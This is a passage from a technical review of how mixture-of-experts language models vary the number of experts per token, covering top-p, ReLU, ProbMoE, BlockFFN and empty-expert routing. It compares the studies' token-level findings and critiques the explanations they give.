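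A rival explanation is that mathematical markup gets many experts, whether or not its tokens are complete words. This is plausible because scientific papers from arXiv, mostly LaTeX source, make up only 2.5% of the training text but a seventh of the sample, so the averages for "mu" and "frac" probably come largely from formulas. But four examples are too few to show what the other 96 items in the group are. A tokeniser is also likely to break markup into more pieces than ordinary prose, so the two explanations predict much the same list.

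Word frequency could also explain the list. "To", "that" and "and" are among the most common words in English. The entropy penalty applies each time a token occurs, so the router has had far more training on these words than on "frac", and may have learned to use only a few experts for them.

The same 7 million tokens could be used to separate these explanations. If ambiguity matters, "mu" should get more experts inside an ordinary word than in a formula, where its meaning is clear, but if markup matters, it should get more in the formula. Comparing word pieces with complete words of equal frequency in books, which have little markup, would also test the word-piece explanation.

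If experts went preferentially to tokens rich in meaning, the content word "show" should not be in the same group as "to" and "and". One word does not refute a general tendency, but "show" is one of only four examples that Huang and colleagues chose to illustrate the group.

### Counts by source, task and layer

Huang and colleagues also averaged the counts over whole kinds of text. The totals below are the averages multiplied by the 24 layers.

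| Text | Average layer fanout | Average total fanout |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 1.90 | 45.6 |
| GitHub code | 1.88 | 45.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 1.87 | 44.9 |
| C4 (web pages) | 1.84 | 44.2 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 1.82 | 43.7 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 1.79 | 43.0 |
| Wikipedia | 1.78 | 42.7 |
| Books | 1.73 | 41.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1.72 | 41.3 |

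Papers and code average the most experts per token and books the fewest, which fits the markup explanation. Stack Exchange does not fit it, because it has a lot of code and many formulas but averages fewer experts than ordinary web pages. The differences are also small, with arXiv only about 10% above books.

Huang and colleagues put more weight on differences between tasks, which they took as evidence that the model applies more computation to harder problems. The model used more experts per token on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of problem that require several steps of reasoning, than on the four easier tasks they measured, where it averaged between 1.72 and 1.76. Top-p routing also improved the model's score most on BIG-Bench Hard, from 23.3 with ordinary top-2 routing to 25.6, compared with an average improvement of 0.7 points over the five tasks.

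However, they measured these counts on the question and the correct answer joined into one text, so the model did not have to solve anything. BIG-Bench Hard also differs from PIQA in wording and format, not only in difficulty. BIG-Bench Hard's average count is between those of GitHub code and ordinary web pages, which contain no problem to solve. Its count may be higher than PIQA's because of the kinds of tokens in the questions.

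#### What the layer pattern does to a total

In this model, the count falls steadily with depth, from up to four experts per token in the lowest layer to one in the top layer. Huang and colleagues suggest that using more experts in the lower layers builds better basic representations, and that using fewer in the upper layers prevents "overthinking", their term for later layers spoiling an answer that earlier ones had already reached. They did not test this by forcing a different pattern on the model.

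Because of this pattern, differences in total fanout come mostly from the lower layers. If every token gets one expert in the top layer, that layer doesn't add to the differences. If a token gets four experts instead of two in each of the lowest five layers, and the same number as other tokens in the remaining nineteen, its total is higher by 10, nearly a quarter of the average total.

In the lower layers, the hidden state still depends heavily on the token itself. High totals in this model may therefore reflect a token's spelling and frequency more than its role in the sentence. Counts for each layer would show whether they do, but the token study gives only overall averages.

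### Later models with top-p routing

Later work shows that top-p routing does not always produce the layer pattern. In *DTop-p MoE*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer on 100 billion tokens. With a fixed threshold, the average number of experts per token first dropped sharply and then rose again. A threshold of 0.40 gave more than 12 experts per token for most of training but only slightly outperformed ordinary routing with 8.

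Jin and colleagues therefore added a controller that adjusts the threshold $p$ after each batch, lowering it if the average count is above a target of 8 and raising it if the average is below. They kept the entropy penalty, but it can no longer reduce the average for long, because the controller raises $p$ when the penalty concentrates the probabilities. As with Expert Threshold routing, a high count for one token then requires lower counts for other tokens.

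They also rescaled the scores in each layer with a learned factor that makes the probabilities more or less concentrated. The model used about one expert per token in its first three layers and more than eight in its last four, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. It averaged 50.9 over 13 benchmarks, against 49.3 for a fixed threshold and 49.0 for ordinary routing. Top-p routing can evidently work well without using more experts in the early layers than in the late ones.

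The new method also reduced the standard deviation of counts between tokens from about 4 experts to about 1. Jin and colleagues say the number of experts still depends on a token's difficulty, but they analyze the counts by layer and overall average, not by kind of token. *UniMoE-Audio* (2025), on a top-p model for speech and music, likewise reports one to three experts for most tokens in the first few layers and a peak around layer 12. It attributes the variation within a layer to "hard" and "easy" tokens. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) uses top-p selection in a larger model that handles several kinds of media, but evidence about which tokens benefit is more limited than the method's use.

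#### Learned counts that started from top-p

*Ada-K Routing* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown by kind of word, though its method uses top-p only as a starting point. The researchers took trained models that used a fixed number of experts per token and added a small network to each layer to choose the number for each token. They first trained these networks to imitate top-p counts, then used reinforcement learning to reward good predictions of the text and penalize high counts. The original router stayed unchanged and still ranked the experts.

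In a Qwen model with 60 routed experts, the method reduced the average number run per token from the usual 4 to 2.58. Yue and colleagues sorted 51 million benchmark tokens by part of speech, leaving out tokens that occurred 1,000 times or fewer. Nouns and verbs got the most experts, and conjunctions and punctuation got fewer. They concluded that the method gives more resources to tokens "rich in semantic information". Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a different model more than a year later.

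This result is hard to reconcile with a low count for "show", but the findings may agree more than the categories show. Yue and colleagues used an automatic tagger made for whole words. Such taggers often label unfamiliar fragments as nouns, so fragments like "frac" could have raised the average for nouns. They also report no separate figures for numerals, articles, pronouns or prepositions, so conjunctions have to represent function words in general.

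Their comparison of methods shows that the router's uncertainty is a poor guide to where experts help, at least in a model trained with a fixed number of experts per token. The original Qwen model averaged 54.43 on six benchmarks. Top-p with a threshold of 0.4 used 28.6% fewer experts and scored 53.60, barely above the 53.44 scored by a version with exactly three experts per token. The version with learned counts used 35.5% fewer experts than the original and scored 55.13.

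#### The same explanation for opposite tokens

In *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) directly measured how widely a router spread weight across experts. They recorded the entropy of the weights for 10,000 tokens of web text, in a model with 16 experts per layer. The model gives every expert some weight instead of using top-p. Each weight depends on how well a token's hidden state fits a set of directions learned for that expert.

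Function words and punctuation had a mean entropy above 1.8, about the same as an even spread over six experts. The model's average was 1.42, equivalent to about four experts. Code and mathematics were more concentrated, with one expert ranked first for 78% of code tokens and 65% of numbers and mathematical tokens. A top-p rule applied to these weights would probably select more experts for "the" than for "48".

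Shihab and colleagues say function words have high entropy because they are "genuinely ambiguous". Huang and colleagues say word pieces get many experts because they are ambiguous, while "to" and "that" get few because their meaning is definite. Without a measure of ambiguity independent of the router, the same explanation can fit either result.

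## ReLU routers and the low expert counts of numbers and keywords

Under top-p routing, a token gets many experts when the router spreads its probability over many of them. Under ReLU routing, an expert runs whenever its router logit is above zero, regardless of the other experts' logits. In one family of ReLU-routed models, digits and program keywords use about half as many experts as pronouns. This conflicts directly with the pattern that Sun and colleagues described.

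### An expert runs when its score is positive

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, applied it to the router logits and used the result as the gate value:

$$p_{t,i} = \max(0,\ r_{t,i})$$

If a token's router logits for four experts are 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 and −1.3, experts 1 and 3 run, with gate values 0.7 and 0.1. Another token might use all four experts or none.

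The main aim of ReLU routing was smoother training. Under top-k routing, when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can replace one expert with the other and make the layer's output jump. An expert's gate value under ReLU routing is near zero when it switches on or off, so the switch hardly changes the output.

Nothing in the rule itself keeps the count low, and training tends to turn on too many experts. Wang, Zhu and Chen therefore added a penalty on the gate values to the training loss. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, it is

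$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{LT} \sum_{l} \sum_{t} \sum_{i} p_{t,i}^{(l)}$$

After each training step, the algorithm compares the average number of running experts with a target. It multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.2 if the average is too high and divides it by 1.2 if the average is too low. Most experts run at first because $\lambda$ starts at 0.00000001, but the average reaches the target within about the first 100 of the 60,000 steps. An extra weight increases the penalty on experts that receive more than their share of tokens.

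The target applies to the average over all tokens and layers, so here too, high counts for some tokens require low counts for others.

### More experts for rare tokens

Wang, Zhu and Chen examined the number of experts per token in a model with 12 layers, 8 experts per layer and a target of one expert per token. It has 777 million parameters, of which about 182 million are active for an average token. They trained it on 30 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code. For each item in the vocabulary, they compared the average number of experts with how often the item occurs.

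Rarer tokens tended to get more experts. For example, "©", "OTAL" and "@#" got more, while the space, the newline and "the" got fewer. *ProbMoE* found the same relation with a different router.

Such a frequency effect would produce part of Sun and colleagues' pattern even if meaning played no role. Function words and whitespace would get few experts because they are so common in the training text, while "72", "<<" and many variable names would get many because they are rare.

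Frequency also explains the examples at the top of the ranking better than meaning does. "OTAL" is presumably a piece of "TOTAL", and "@#" is two symbols. If tokens rich in meaning got more experts, these two should rank below ordinary nouns and verbs. But six examples are too few to show how closely the expert count follows frequency across the vocabulary, and rare tokens differ from common ones in other ways, such as how often they are fragments of words.

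#### The comparison with Huffman coding

Wang, Zhu and Chen compared this pattern to Huffman coding, which stores text in fewer bits by giving common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. For example, if four symbols make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a text, Huffman coding can give them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. These average 1.75 bits per symbol, while codes of equal length would need 2 bits. They suggested that the model similarly "compresses" common tokens by using few experts and represents rare ones with a richer combination.

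The comparison describes the direction of the effect but does not explain it. Rare symbols need long codes because each symbol must have its own code and there are only a few short ones. Tokens do not need their own sets of experts, because the hidden state already carries each token's identity. Thousands of different tokens can therefore use the same single expert and still get different outputs.

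The training loss doesn't favour short "codes" for common tokens either. As a simplification, let token $v$ make up a fraction $f_v$ of the text and use $n_v$ experts, with an average prediction loss of $\ell_v(n_v)$. If the penalty charges $\lambda$ for each expert, training tries to minimise

$$\sum_v f_v \big[\, \ell_v(n_v) + \lambda\, n_v \,\big]$$

The frequency $f_v$ multiplies both the benefit of an extra expert and the penalty for using it. If we could choose $n_v$ separately for each token, we would add experts until the next one lowered the loss by less than $\lambda$, and $f_v$ would make no difference. The same argument holds when the penalty depends on the size of the gates, as the real one does.

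Frequency must therefore act indirectly. Experts may learn mostly from common tokens, so that one expert suits "the" well but "©" needs a mixture, which is close to Wang, Zhu and Chen's idea. Alternatively, the router may have had too few examples of "©" to learn which experts the token doesn't need. Most experts run at the start of training, so some of those that run for "©" may be left over from then. Counts from several stages of training would help to separate these explanations, because leftover experts should switch off as training goes on.

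#### Whether the extra experts help

ReMoE predicts text slightly better than a comparable model with fixed top-1 routing, with a loss of 1.921 instead of 1.936. About half of this gain may come from the first 100 steps, when most experts run. When Wang, Zhu and Chen similarly started the top-1 model with six experts per token, its loss fell to 1.928. The remaining difference of 0.007 could come from the varying number of experts per token or from the smoother training.

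Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*. They removed the separate router and let each expert compute its own score from the hidden state. The expert subtracts a learned threshold from its score, applies ReLU and runs if the result is large enough. During training, a two-part balancing penalty discourages uneven loads across experts and uneven expert counts across tokens.

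In a model with about 95 million parameters, perplexity was 28.43 with a penalty only on uneven loads, 28.41 with a penalty only on uneven counts, and 28.34 with an equal mix of the two. These differences are tiny. If some tokens needed many more experts than others, penalising uneven counts should have made the predictions noticeably worse. The penalty does not force the counts to be equal, so some useful variation may have remained. Even so, the people who train the model partly decide how much the counts vary.

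### Rarer tokens in fine-tuning

Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LD-MoLE*, found a similar relation with frequency when they fine-tuned language models such as Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on question-answering and classification tasks. Their experts are LoRA modules rather than feed-forward networks. Each module is a pair of small matrices that adds a correction to the output of a fixed weight matrix. They attached eight modules to each of the main weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

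Their router uses a ReLU with a threshold that changes from token to token. The gate value is

$$p_{t,i} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_{t,i} - \tau_t}{1 - s_t}\right)$$

where a small network computes $s_t$, a number below 1, from the hidden state. The router then sets the threshold $\tau_t$ so that the gates sum to 1, which guarantees every token at least one expert. Suppose that a token's logits with four experts are 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5. With $s_t = 0.9$ only the first expert runs. With $s_t = 0$ the first two run, with gates of 0.6 and 0.4, and with $s_t = -1$ the first three run. The same scores can therefore give different counts, depending on $s_t$.

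Zhuang and colleagues introduced this rule partly because the plain ReLU rule can leave a token with no expert. In their version of ReMoE with LoRA modules, the average number of experts per token in the upper layers often fell below one.

Among the 200 most common tokens in the data, the rarer ones used more experts on average. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that harder tokens need more experts, but they had measured frequency rather than difficulty. They also note that the most frequent tokens tend to be part of the prompt or its context. In the question-answering tasks, they computed the prediction loss only on the answers, so the model never had to predict tokens in the prompt or context. Extra experts for those tokens could help only indirectly, through the attention of later tokens. The position of common tokens, rather than their frequency, may therefore explain why they got few experts.

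### Two peaks in BlockFFN

*BlockFFN* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that numbers can get few experts. It presents ReLU-routed models designed for phones and other small devices. The main models have 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and 40 to 56 experts per layer, of which roughly a fifth run for an average token. A normalisation step after the ReLU rescales the gate values, so the training penalties can change which experts run without directly shrinking the gates.

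Song and colleagues measured the average share of experts that run for each item in the vocabulary, using held-out text with the same mixture of sources as the training data. The shares formed two peaks:

| Average share of experts that run | In a layer of 48 experts | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% (smaller peak) | 5 to 7 | digits such as "0" and "1", single letters such as "a" and "b", keywords such as "import" and "return" |
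| 20–25% (larger peak) | 10 to 12 | English pronouns, Chinese characters |

The BlockFFN results reverse Sun and colleagues' claim for three kinds of token. Numbers and program keywords had high expert counts in Sun and colleagues' passages but are in BlockFFN's low group. Pronouns are in BlockFFN's high group, although they are function words, which had low counts according to Sun and colleagues. Single letters may add a partial reversal for identifiers, since programmers often use them as variable names.

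The reversal covers only part of each category. Song and colleagues give single digits as examples of numbers, while Sun and colleagues give "48" and "72". Their list doesn't mention articles, prepositions or conjunctions, so it doesn't show that function words in general get many experts. However, the counts are averages over a large body of text, like those of Huang and colleagues, rather than colours in a few passages.

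#### Fixed meanings as an explanation

Song and colleagues suggest that tokens in the low group need fewer experts because they have "more deterministic meanings", and that tokens with complex or varied meanings need more. Huang and colleagues explain top-p routing in much the same way, but they found "that", which is often a pronoun, among the tokens with the fewest experts.

The low group also probably lacks fixed meanings. The digit "0" means something different in "10", "2050" and "0.5". "Return" is a command in Python but also an ordinary English verb and noun, and "a" can be an article, a letter or a variable. Variable names, like pronouns, refer to different things in different contexts.

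Frequency doesn't explain the two groups either. Pronouns such as "it" and "you" are among the most common words in English, so they should get few experts if they follow the pattern in ReMoE.

A third explanation is that the peaks reflect kinds of text. Keywords, single letters and many digits appear in code, pronouns appear mostly in stories and conversation, and Chinese characters appear in Chinese text. If code as a whole used fewer experts than prose, its typical tokens would have low averages whatever they meant. Wang, Zhu and Chen found in ReMoE that the average count differs between kinds of text, especially in the deeper layers. BlockFFN's training method makes such an effect more likely.

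### Losses that make neighbouring tokens alike

A small device can save time by loading an expert once and using it for several tokens in a row. Song and colleagues therefore added two training losses that encourage neighbouring tokens to share experts and keep the total number of experts low.

The activation locality loss compares each token with the next one. It first turns every router logit into a number close to 1 if the expert runs and close to 0 if it does not:

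$$a_{t,i} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha r_{t,i}}}$$

A large $\alpha$ makes the change from 0 to 1 sharp. The loss is then the average, over all tokens and experts, of

$$-\big[\,a_{t+1,i} \ln a_{t,i} + (1 - a_{t+1,i}) \ln (1 - a_{t,i})\,\big]$$

With $\alpha = 10$, for example, an expert with a logit of 0.5 at both positions adds a term of 0.04. If the logit changes from 0.5 to −0.5, so that the expert switches off, the term is about 5. Training therefore discourages any change of experts between neighbouring tokens, whatever those tokens are.

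The chunk sparsification loss looks at several consecutive tokens together. It rescales each token's gates to sum to 1 and treats the result, $q_{k,i}$, as the probability that token $k$ uses expert $i$. For a chunk of $m$ tokens, the probability that at least one of them uses the expert is

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{m} (1 - q_{k,i})$$

The loss is the average of this probability over all experts. If each of eight tokens uses an expert with probability 0.1, the probability for that expert is 0.57. If one token uses it with probability 0.8 and the others never do, it is 0.8, although the tokens' probabilities sum to 0.8 in both cases. So this loss, too, is lower when neighbouring tokens share experts than when each expert serves a single token, and it is lowest when all the tokens in the chunk use the same single expert.

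#### How the losses affect the counts

Song and colleagues trained their smallest model with and without these losses. They measured perplexity on held-out text, and the expert counts are out of 48.

| Losses added | Experts per token | Experts used by 8 consecutive tokens together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 40.9 | 14.85 |
| Locality only | 17.5 | 22.8 | 14.89 |
| Chunk only | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.66 |
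| Both | 9.3 | 13.7 | 14.88 |

The model uses 15 fewer experts per token with both losses than with neither, and its predictions are almost as good. Many of the extra experts evidently add little, as in Huang and colleagues' top-p model.

The third column is more relevant to the two peaks. With both losses, an average token uses about 9 experts, and eight consecutive tokens together use only about 14. When Song and colleagues trained ReMoE with the same number of experts on the same data, an average token used about 10 and eight consecutive tokens used about 28. In all four BlockFFN models they measured, 87 to 90% of the experts that run for one token also run for the next.

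A token's expert count in BlockFFN therefore depends partly on the surrounding text. If "return" uses six experts, most of them were probably already active for the previous token, and training discouraged the router from adding others. The high reuse also limits how often the count can drop sharply. When a token with 11 experts precedes one with 6, at most 6 of the 11, or 55%, can carry over. The smallest model's reuse averages 90%, so such drops can make up at most slightly more than a fifth of all steps between tokens, even if the remaining steps keep all their experts.

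A useful test would compare the same token in different kinds of text. If "return" gets more experts in a novel than in a Python program, its low average reflects the surrounding code at least as much as the word itself. The ReMoE model that Song and colleagues trained for comparison could also help, because it has no locality loss. If its counts also form two peaks, with digits and keywords in the lower one, the losses cannot be the main cause.

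These doubts concern why the counts are low. They do not support the general claim about meaning, because even if the low counts are a property of whole passages, passages where digits and keywords usually appear still get fewer experts than passages with many pronouns.

*DECO* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, keeps ReLU routing but replaces both losses with a penalty on the entropy of the gates. With about 20% of the routed experts running, its models matched ordinary models with the same total number of parameters and the same amount of training text. Expert counts by kind of token would be easier to interpret in a DECO model than in BlockFFN, because nothing in DECO's training directly ties a digit's experts to those of the token before it.

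## ProbMoE, where numerals get fewer experts than punctuation

BlockFFN's low expert counts for digits could come partly from its training losses. But in *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues also found low counts for numerals with a router trained without such losses. As in ReLU routing, an expert generally runs when its router logit is above zero, but the number of experts per token must stay between a minimum and a maximum.

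*ProbMoE* is a method for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Zhao and colleagues applied it to two models that had always run a fixed number of experts per token. OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 layers of 64 experts and normally runs 8 for each token. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B has 24 layers of 60 routed experts and normally runs 4, plus its shared experts. In ProbMoE's Dynamic-k version, the normal number becomes the maximum, so a token can get fewer experts.

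### The most likely set of experts

Dynamic-k first turns each router logit into a probability of selection, $\sigma(r_i) = 1/(1+e^{-r_i})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half. If the router selected each expert independently, the probability of getting exactly the set $S$ would be

$$\prod_{i \in S} \sigma(r_i) \prod_{i \notin S} \big(1 - \sigma(r_i)\big).$$

Dynamic-k rules out sets with fewer than $k_{\min}$ or more than $k_{\max}$ experts and rescales the probabilities of the remaining sets to sum to 1. The trained model runs the most likely remaining set.

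We can find that set without comparing them all. Divide the expression above by the product of $1-\sigma(r_i)$ over every expert. This number is the same for all sets, so the division doesn't change which set is most likely. Since $\sigma(r_i)/(1-\sigma(r_i)) = e^{r_i}$, what remains is

$$\prod_{i \in S} e^{r_i} = \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in S} r_i\Big).$$

The most likely set is therefore the one whose logits have the largest sum. Only experts with positive logits raise the sum, so without limits on its size, the set would contain exactly the experts with $r_i > 0$. If there are more than $k_{\max}$ of these, the model keeps the $k_{\max}$ with the highest logits. If there are fewer than $k_{\min}$, it adds the next-highest-scoring experts until it has $k_{\min}$.

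Take five experts with logits 1.5, 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.1, and limits of 2 and 4. The best set of each size consists of the highest-scoring experts:

| Experts in the set | Sum of logits | Sum of softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.0 | 0.96 |

The middle set has the largest sum of logits, so the token gets three experts.

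#### A mistake in the printed algorithm

The algorithm printed in the paper for this step instead converts the logits to softmax probabilities, ranks them, adds them up from the largest down, and chooses the number of experts between $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$ with the largest running sum. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so each extra expert increases the sum, as in the last column of the table. The algorithm as printed would therefore give every token $k_{\max}$ experts.

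Zhao and colleagues cannot have run it that way, because they report an average of 5.02 experts per token in a test with limits of 4 and 8. Summing the logits instead of the softmax probabilities would give the rule derived above, so the error may be in only one line. The definition in the text, which selects the most likely set within the limits, is the better guide to how they got the counts.

#### Random sets during training

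During training, the model draws a set at random instead of taking the most likely one. It first draws a size, then a set of that size. For this it needs the probability of every size, which it builds up one expert at a time. With $A(i,k)$ for the probability that exactly $k$ of the first $i$ experts are selected,

$$A(i,k) = \sigma(r_i)\,A(i-1,k-1) + \big(1-\sigma(r_i)\big)\,A(i-1,k).$$

The first term covers the case where expert $i$ is selected and the second the case where it isn't.

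The draw gives each expert a zero or a one, which training can't adjust directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the router with each expert's exact probability of being in the drawn set, which changes smoothly with the logits. If an expert's output lowers the loss, training makes that expert more likely to run. Expert Threshold routing has no such signal for the selection, so ProbMoE's counts are more directly connected to what helps prediction. The connection is still loose, because ProbMoE has only the two limits, with no penalty for running extra experts and no target for the average count.

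The random sets drawn during training can also be larger than the set the finished model uses. Suppose 5 of OLMoE's 64 experts have a logit of 1 for some token and the other 59 have a logit of −2. With limits of 4 and 8 experts, the most likely set contains just the five. But before the limits apply, each of the other 59 has a 12% chance of selection, so together they add about seven experts to a typical draw. Within the limits, about three-quarters of draws contain seven or eight experts. A token that gets few experts in the finished model may therefore have had more during training.

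### Newlines and question marks above numerals

To see which tokens get more experts, Zhao and colleagues averaged the count for each item in the vocabulary over 656,000 tokens of text. The model was presumably OLMoE, since the count in the Qwen model hardly seems to vary at all. They then listed examples from the top and bottom fifths of the ranking:

| Average number of experts | Examples |
|---|---|
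| Top 20% | newline, ":", "?", "ons", "eli" |
| Bottom 20% | "16", "5", "downward", "Meat", "reduce" |

The ProbMoE paper describes the tokens that get few experts as typically numerals or "semantically concrete words", and those that get many as punctuation, word fragments and symbols that depend on context.

These examples nearly reverse the ranking in Sun and colleagues' appendix, where numbers had high counts and punctuation and whitespace had low ones. They also strengthen the evidence from BlockFFN, whose examples were single digits, which are often only parts of numbers. But in ProbMoE "16" is a single token, like Sun and colleagues' "48", and it still ranks low.

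The words in the bottom group conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that nouns and verbs get more experts than punctuation. "Meat" is a noun and "reduce" is a verb, but both rank below the colon here. Five examples can't establish an average for all nouns or verbs, so the studies may disagree more about punctuation than about content words.

#### The examples and the frequency effect

Zhao and colleagues also report that rarer tokens get more experts than common ones, with the average changing gradually across the whole range of frequencies. Wang, Zhu and Chen had found the same in ReMoE. Yet most of the examples don't fit this relation. The newline, the colon and the question mark are in the top group, though they are among the most common tokens in almost any text, and the uncommon tokens "Downward" and "Meat" with a capital letter are in the bottom group. Only the numerals, which are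 common and get few experts, clearly fit.

This is not a contradiction, because a relation between averages can hold even if many individual tokens don't follow it. But frequency evidently can't explain why the newline gets more experts than "16". ReMoE and ProbMoE even differ on the newline, which Wang, Zhu and Chen gave as an example of a token with few experts.

Some of the rarer examples may be on the list by chance. A word like "Meat" might occur only a few times in 656,000 tokens, perhaps all in one passage, and its average would then depend heavily on that passage. This is why rare tokens tend to end up at both ends of any ranking by average. Unlike the studies of top-p routing and Ada-K, Zhao and colleagues mention no minimum number of occurrences. The newline, the colon and "5" must have occurred many times, so chance affects their averages much less. The contrast between numerals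 and punctuation is therefore the most reliable part of the list.

Even there, the list gives no averages. Each fifth of the ranking probably contains more than a thousand different tokens, so five examples show little about the rest. Zhao and colleagues also don't identify the text, so "16" could have come mostly from arithmetic or from dates and section numbers in legal documents.

#### Dependence on context as an explanation

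Zhao and colleagues think the model gives more experts to tokens whose meaning is ambiguous or depends on the surrounding structure, and fewer to "frequent, stable tokens". A newline does mean little by itself, and "ons" is only the end of a longer word.

Numerals are harder to explain this way, as BlockFFN's digits were, because what a "5" stands for depends on the context. "Meat" and "downward" are also poor examples of stable tokens if such tokens are supposed to be frequent.

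The top group could instead get more experts because the next token is hard to predict. Newlines, colons and question marks often come just before a new sentence or, in question-and-answer fine-tuning data, before the model's answer, and both can begin in many ways. If this explains the high counts, a colon before an answer should get more experts than a colon inside a time such as "10:30". But Zhao and colleagues' explanation could also predict that difference, because a colon's role depends on its context. Comparing colons that precede easy and hard predictions within the same kind of answer would better distinguish the two explanations.

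### Fewer experts for school mathematics than for law

Zhao and colleagues compared average counts on three tasks, using OLMoE. They give the counts as percentages of the usual eight experts, which convert as follows:

| Task | Share of the usual count | Average layer fanout | Average total fanout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 84.5% | 6.76 | 108.2 |
| Translation | 82.0% | 6.56 | 105.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.0% | 6.40 | 102.4 |

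The order is the same across the layers. GSM8K is at the bottom of this table, but it should be at the top if mathematical content generally drew more processing. Since GSM8K is full of numbers, its position also fits the low expert counts for "16" and "5". But law and mathematics differ by only about 5%, so the table is better evidence against a large preference for mathematics than for a strong preference the other way.

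Zhao and colleagues interpret the order as a sign that the number of experts follows the difficulty of the task. The fixed-count version of ProbMoE on OLMoE has scores compatible with this: 29.0 on law, 31.6 on translation and 50.2 on GSM8K. But the scores are on different scales, so they don't show that law is harder than mathematics. GSM8K answers must exactly match the correct one, while another language model graded the legal answers and translations.

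The tasks are also hard to compare because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE separately on each one, so the three averages come from versions with different routers. The legal version may use more experts on any text, including mathematics. Running all three kinds of text through each version would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

### The meaning of a positive logit

OLMoE and Qwen both learned their routing with a fixed number of experts per token, so zero is an odd cutoff for their logits. Subtracting 0.4 from each of the five logits in the earlier example would change neither their ranking nor their softmax probabilities, which serve as the gate values. The layer's output under fixed top-k routing would therefore be identical. But only two of the logits would still be positive, so the Dynamic-k count would drop from three to two.

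Learning to predict text under fixed routing therefore did not train the original models to give useful experts positive scores and others negative ones. They had to learn this distinction during fine-tuning, which used 927 examples for law, 7,473 for GSM8K and 11,639 for translation.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests that fine-tuning changed the average count very little. They took an OLMoE model fine-tuned on GSM8K with ordinary fixed routing and then applied the Dynamic-k rule, with limits of 4 and 8. This model used 5.04 experts per token, almost the same as the 5.02 used by the model trained with Dynamic-k, but it was less accurate. Their explanation for the ordinary model's low count, that its router concentrates probability on few experts, is incomplete, because subtracting a constant from all the logits can change how many are positive without changing the concentration.

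Given the similar averages, the ranking of tokens may also be left over from the original model. "16" may have had few positive logits before Dynamic-k training. If so, its low count would come from how OLMoE learned to rank experts, and not from the router learning during Dynamic-k training that numerals need less computation. Token averages from the ordinary model would show whether the ranking was already there.

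### Limits that hide differences

The limits also restrict how much the number of experts can vary between tokens. With limits of 4 and 8, a token with no positive logits in a layer gets four experts there, and so does a token with four positive logits. No token can get more than twice as many experts as another, whereas in Expert Threshold routing a token can get anywhere from none to all 16.

The limits may have been even narrower in the comparison of tasks. There, OLMoE averaged 6.40 experts on GSM8K with 48.4% accuracy, compared with 5.02 experts and 44.5% accuracy in the test with limits of 4 and 8. A minimum of 6 would fit the higher average. If that was the setting, at least 60% of the counts on GSM8K must have been exactly 6, because otherwise the average would be above 6.4. The counts would then not reflect most of the variation in the number of positive logits.

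In the Qwen model, the limits seem to have removed the variation entirely. It used an average of 75.00% of its usual four experts on all three tasks, which is exactly three experts per token. Zhao and colleagues set the maximum to the model's usual count but give no minimum for Qwen. If the minimum was three, the simplest explanation is that every token got three experts in every layer. With a lower minimum, the counts would have had to average exactly three on legal text, translations and mathematics, which is very unlikely.

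The Qwen model was then in effect using fixed top-3 routing, so no change in its scores can come from giving some tokens more experts than others. Compared with using four experts, it scored 2.7 points higher on law, 3.2 higher on translation and 4.3 lower on GSM8K. ProbMoE's evidence that numerals get fewer experts than punctuation therefore comes only from OLMoE. The Qwen model's design doesn't prevent variation, since Yue and colleagues obtained varying counts in a Qwen model with the same number of routed experts.

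## Models with experts that do nothing

ProbMoE varies the count by letting the router choose how many experts to run. Another method keeps fixed top-k routing, so every token fills the same number of slots, but adds experts that do almost no computation. The more of these empty experts a token gets, the fewer working ones it runs. LongCat-Flash, a released model with 560 billion parameters, uses this method, and its first layer runs few working experts on numbers.

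### A slot filled with nothing

In *AdaMoE*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2024) added "null experts" to existing models during fine-tuning. A few months later, in *MoE++*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch with three kinds of empty expert. A zero expert returns a vector of zeros, and a copy expert returns the hidden state it received. A constant expert mixes that hidden state with a learned vector, which takes negligible arithmetic.

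Take an invented layer with four working experts, four empty ones and four slots per token. For the token "48", these have the highest router probabilities:

| Slot | Choice | Router probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working expert 2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Empty expert A | 0.22 |
| 3 | Working expert 4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Empty expert B | 0.12 |

The token fills all four slots, but its layer fanout is 2. Another token might fill all four with working experts, or none.

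The output depends on the kind of empty expert. Zeng and colleagues use zero experts by default and rescale the gates of the working experts to sum to 1. Here that gives $0.625\,E_2(x) + 0.375\,E_4(x)$, the same as if the token had only two slots. Copy experts take no computation, but they change the output by adding a multiple of $x$. Without rescaling, the output is $0.30\,E_2(x) + 0.18\,E_4(x) + 0.34\,x$.

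### How training holds the average

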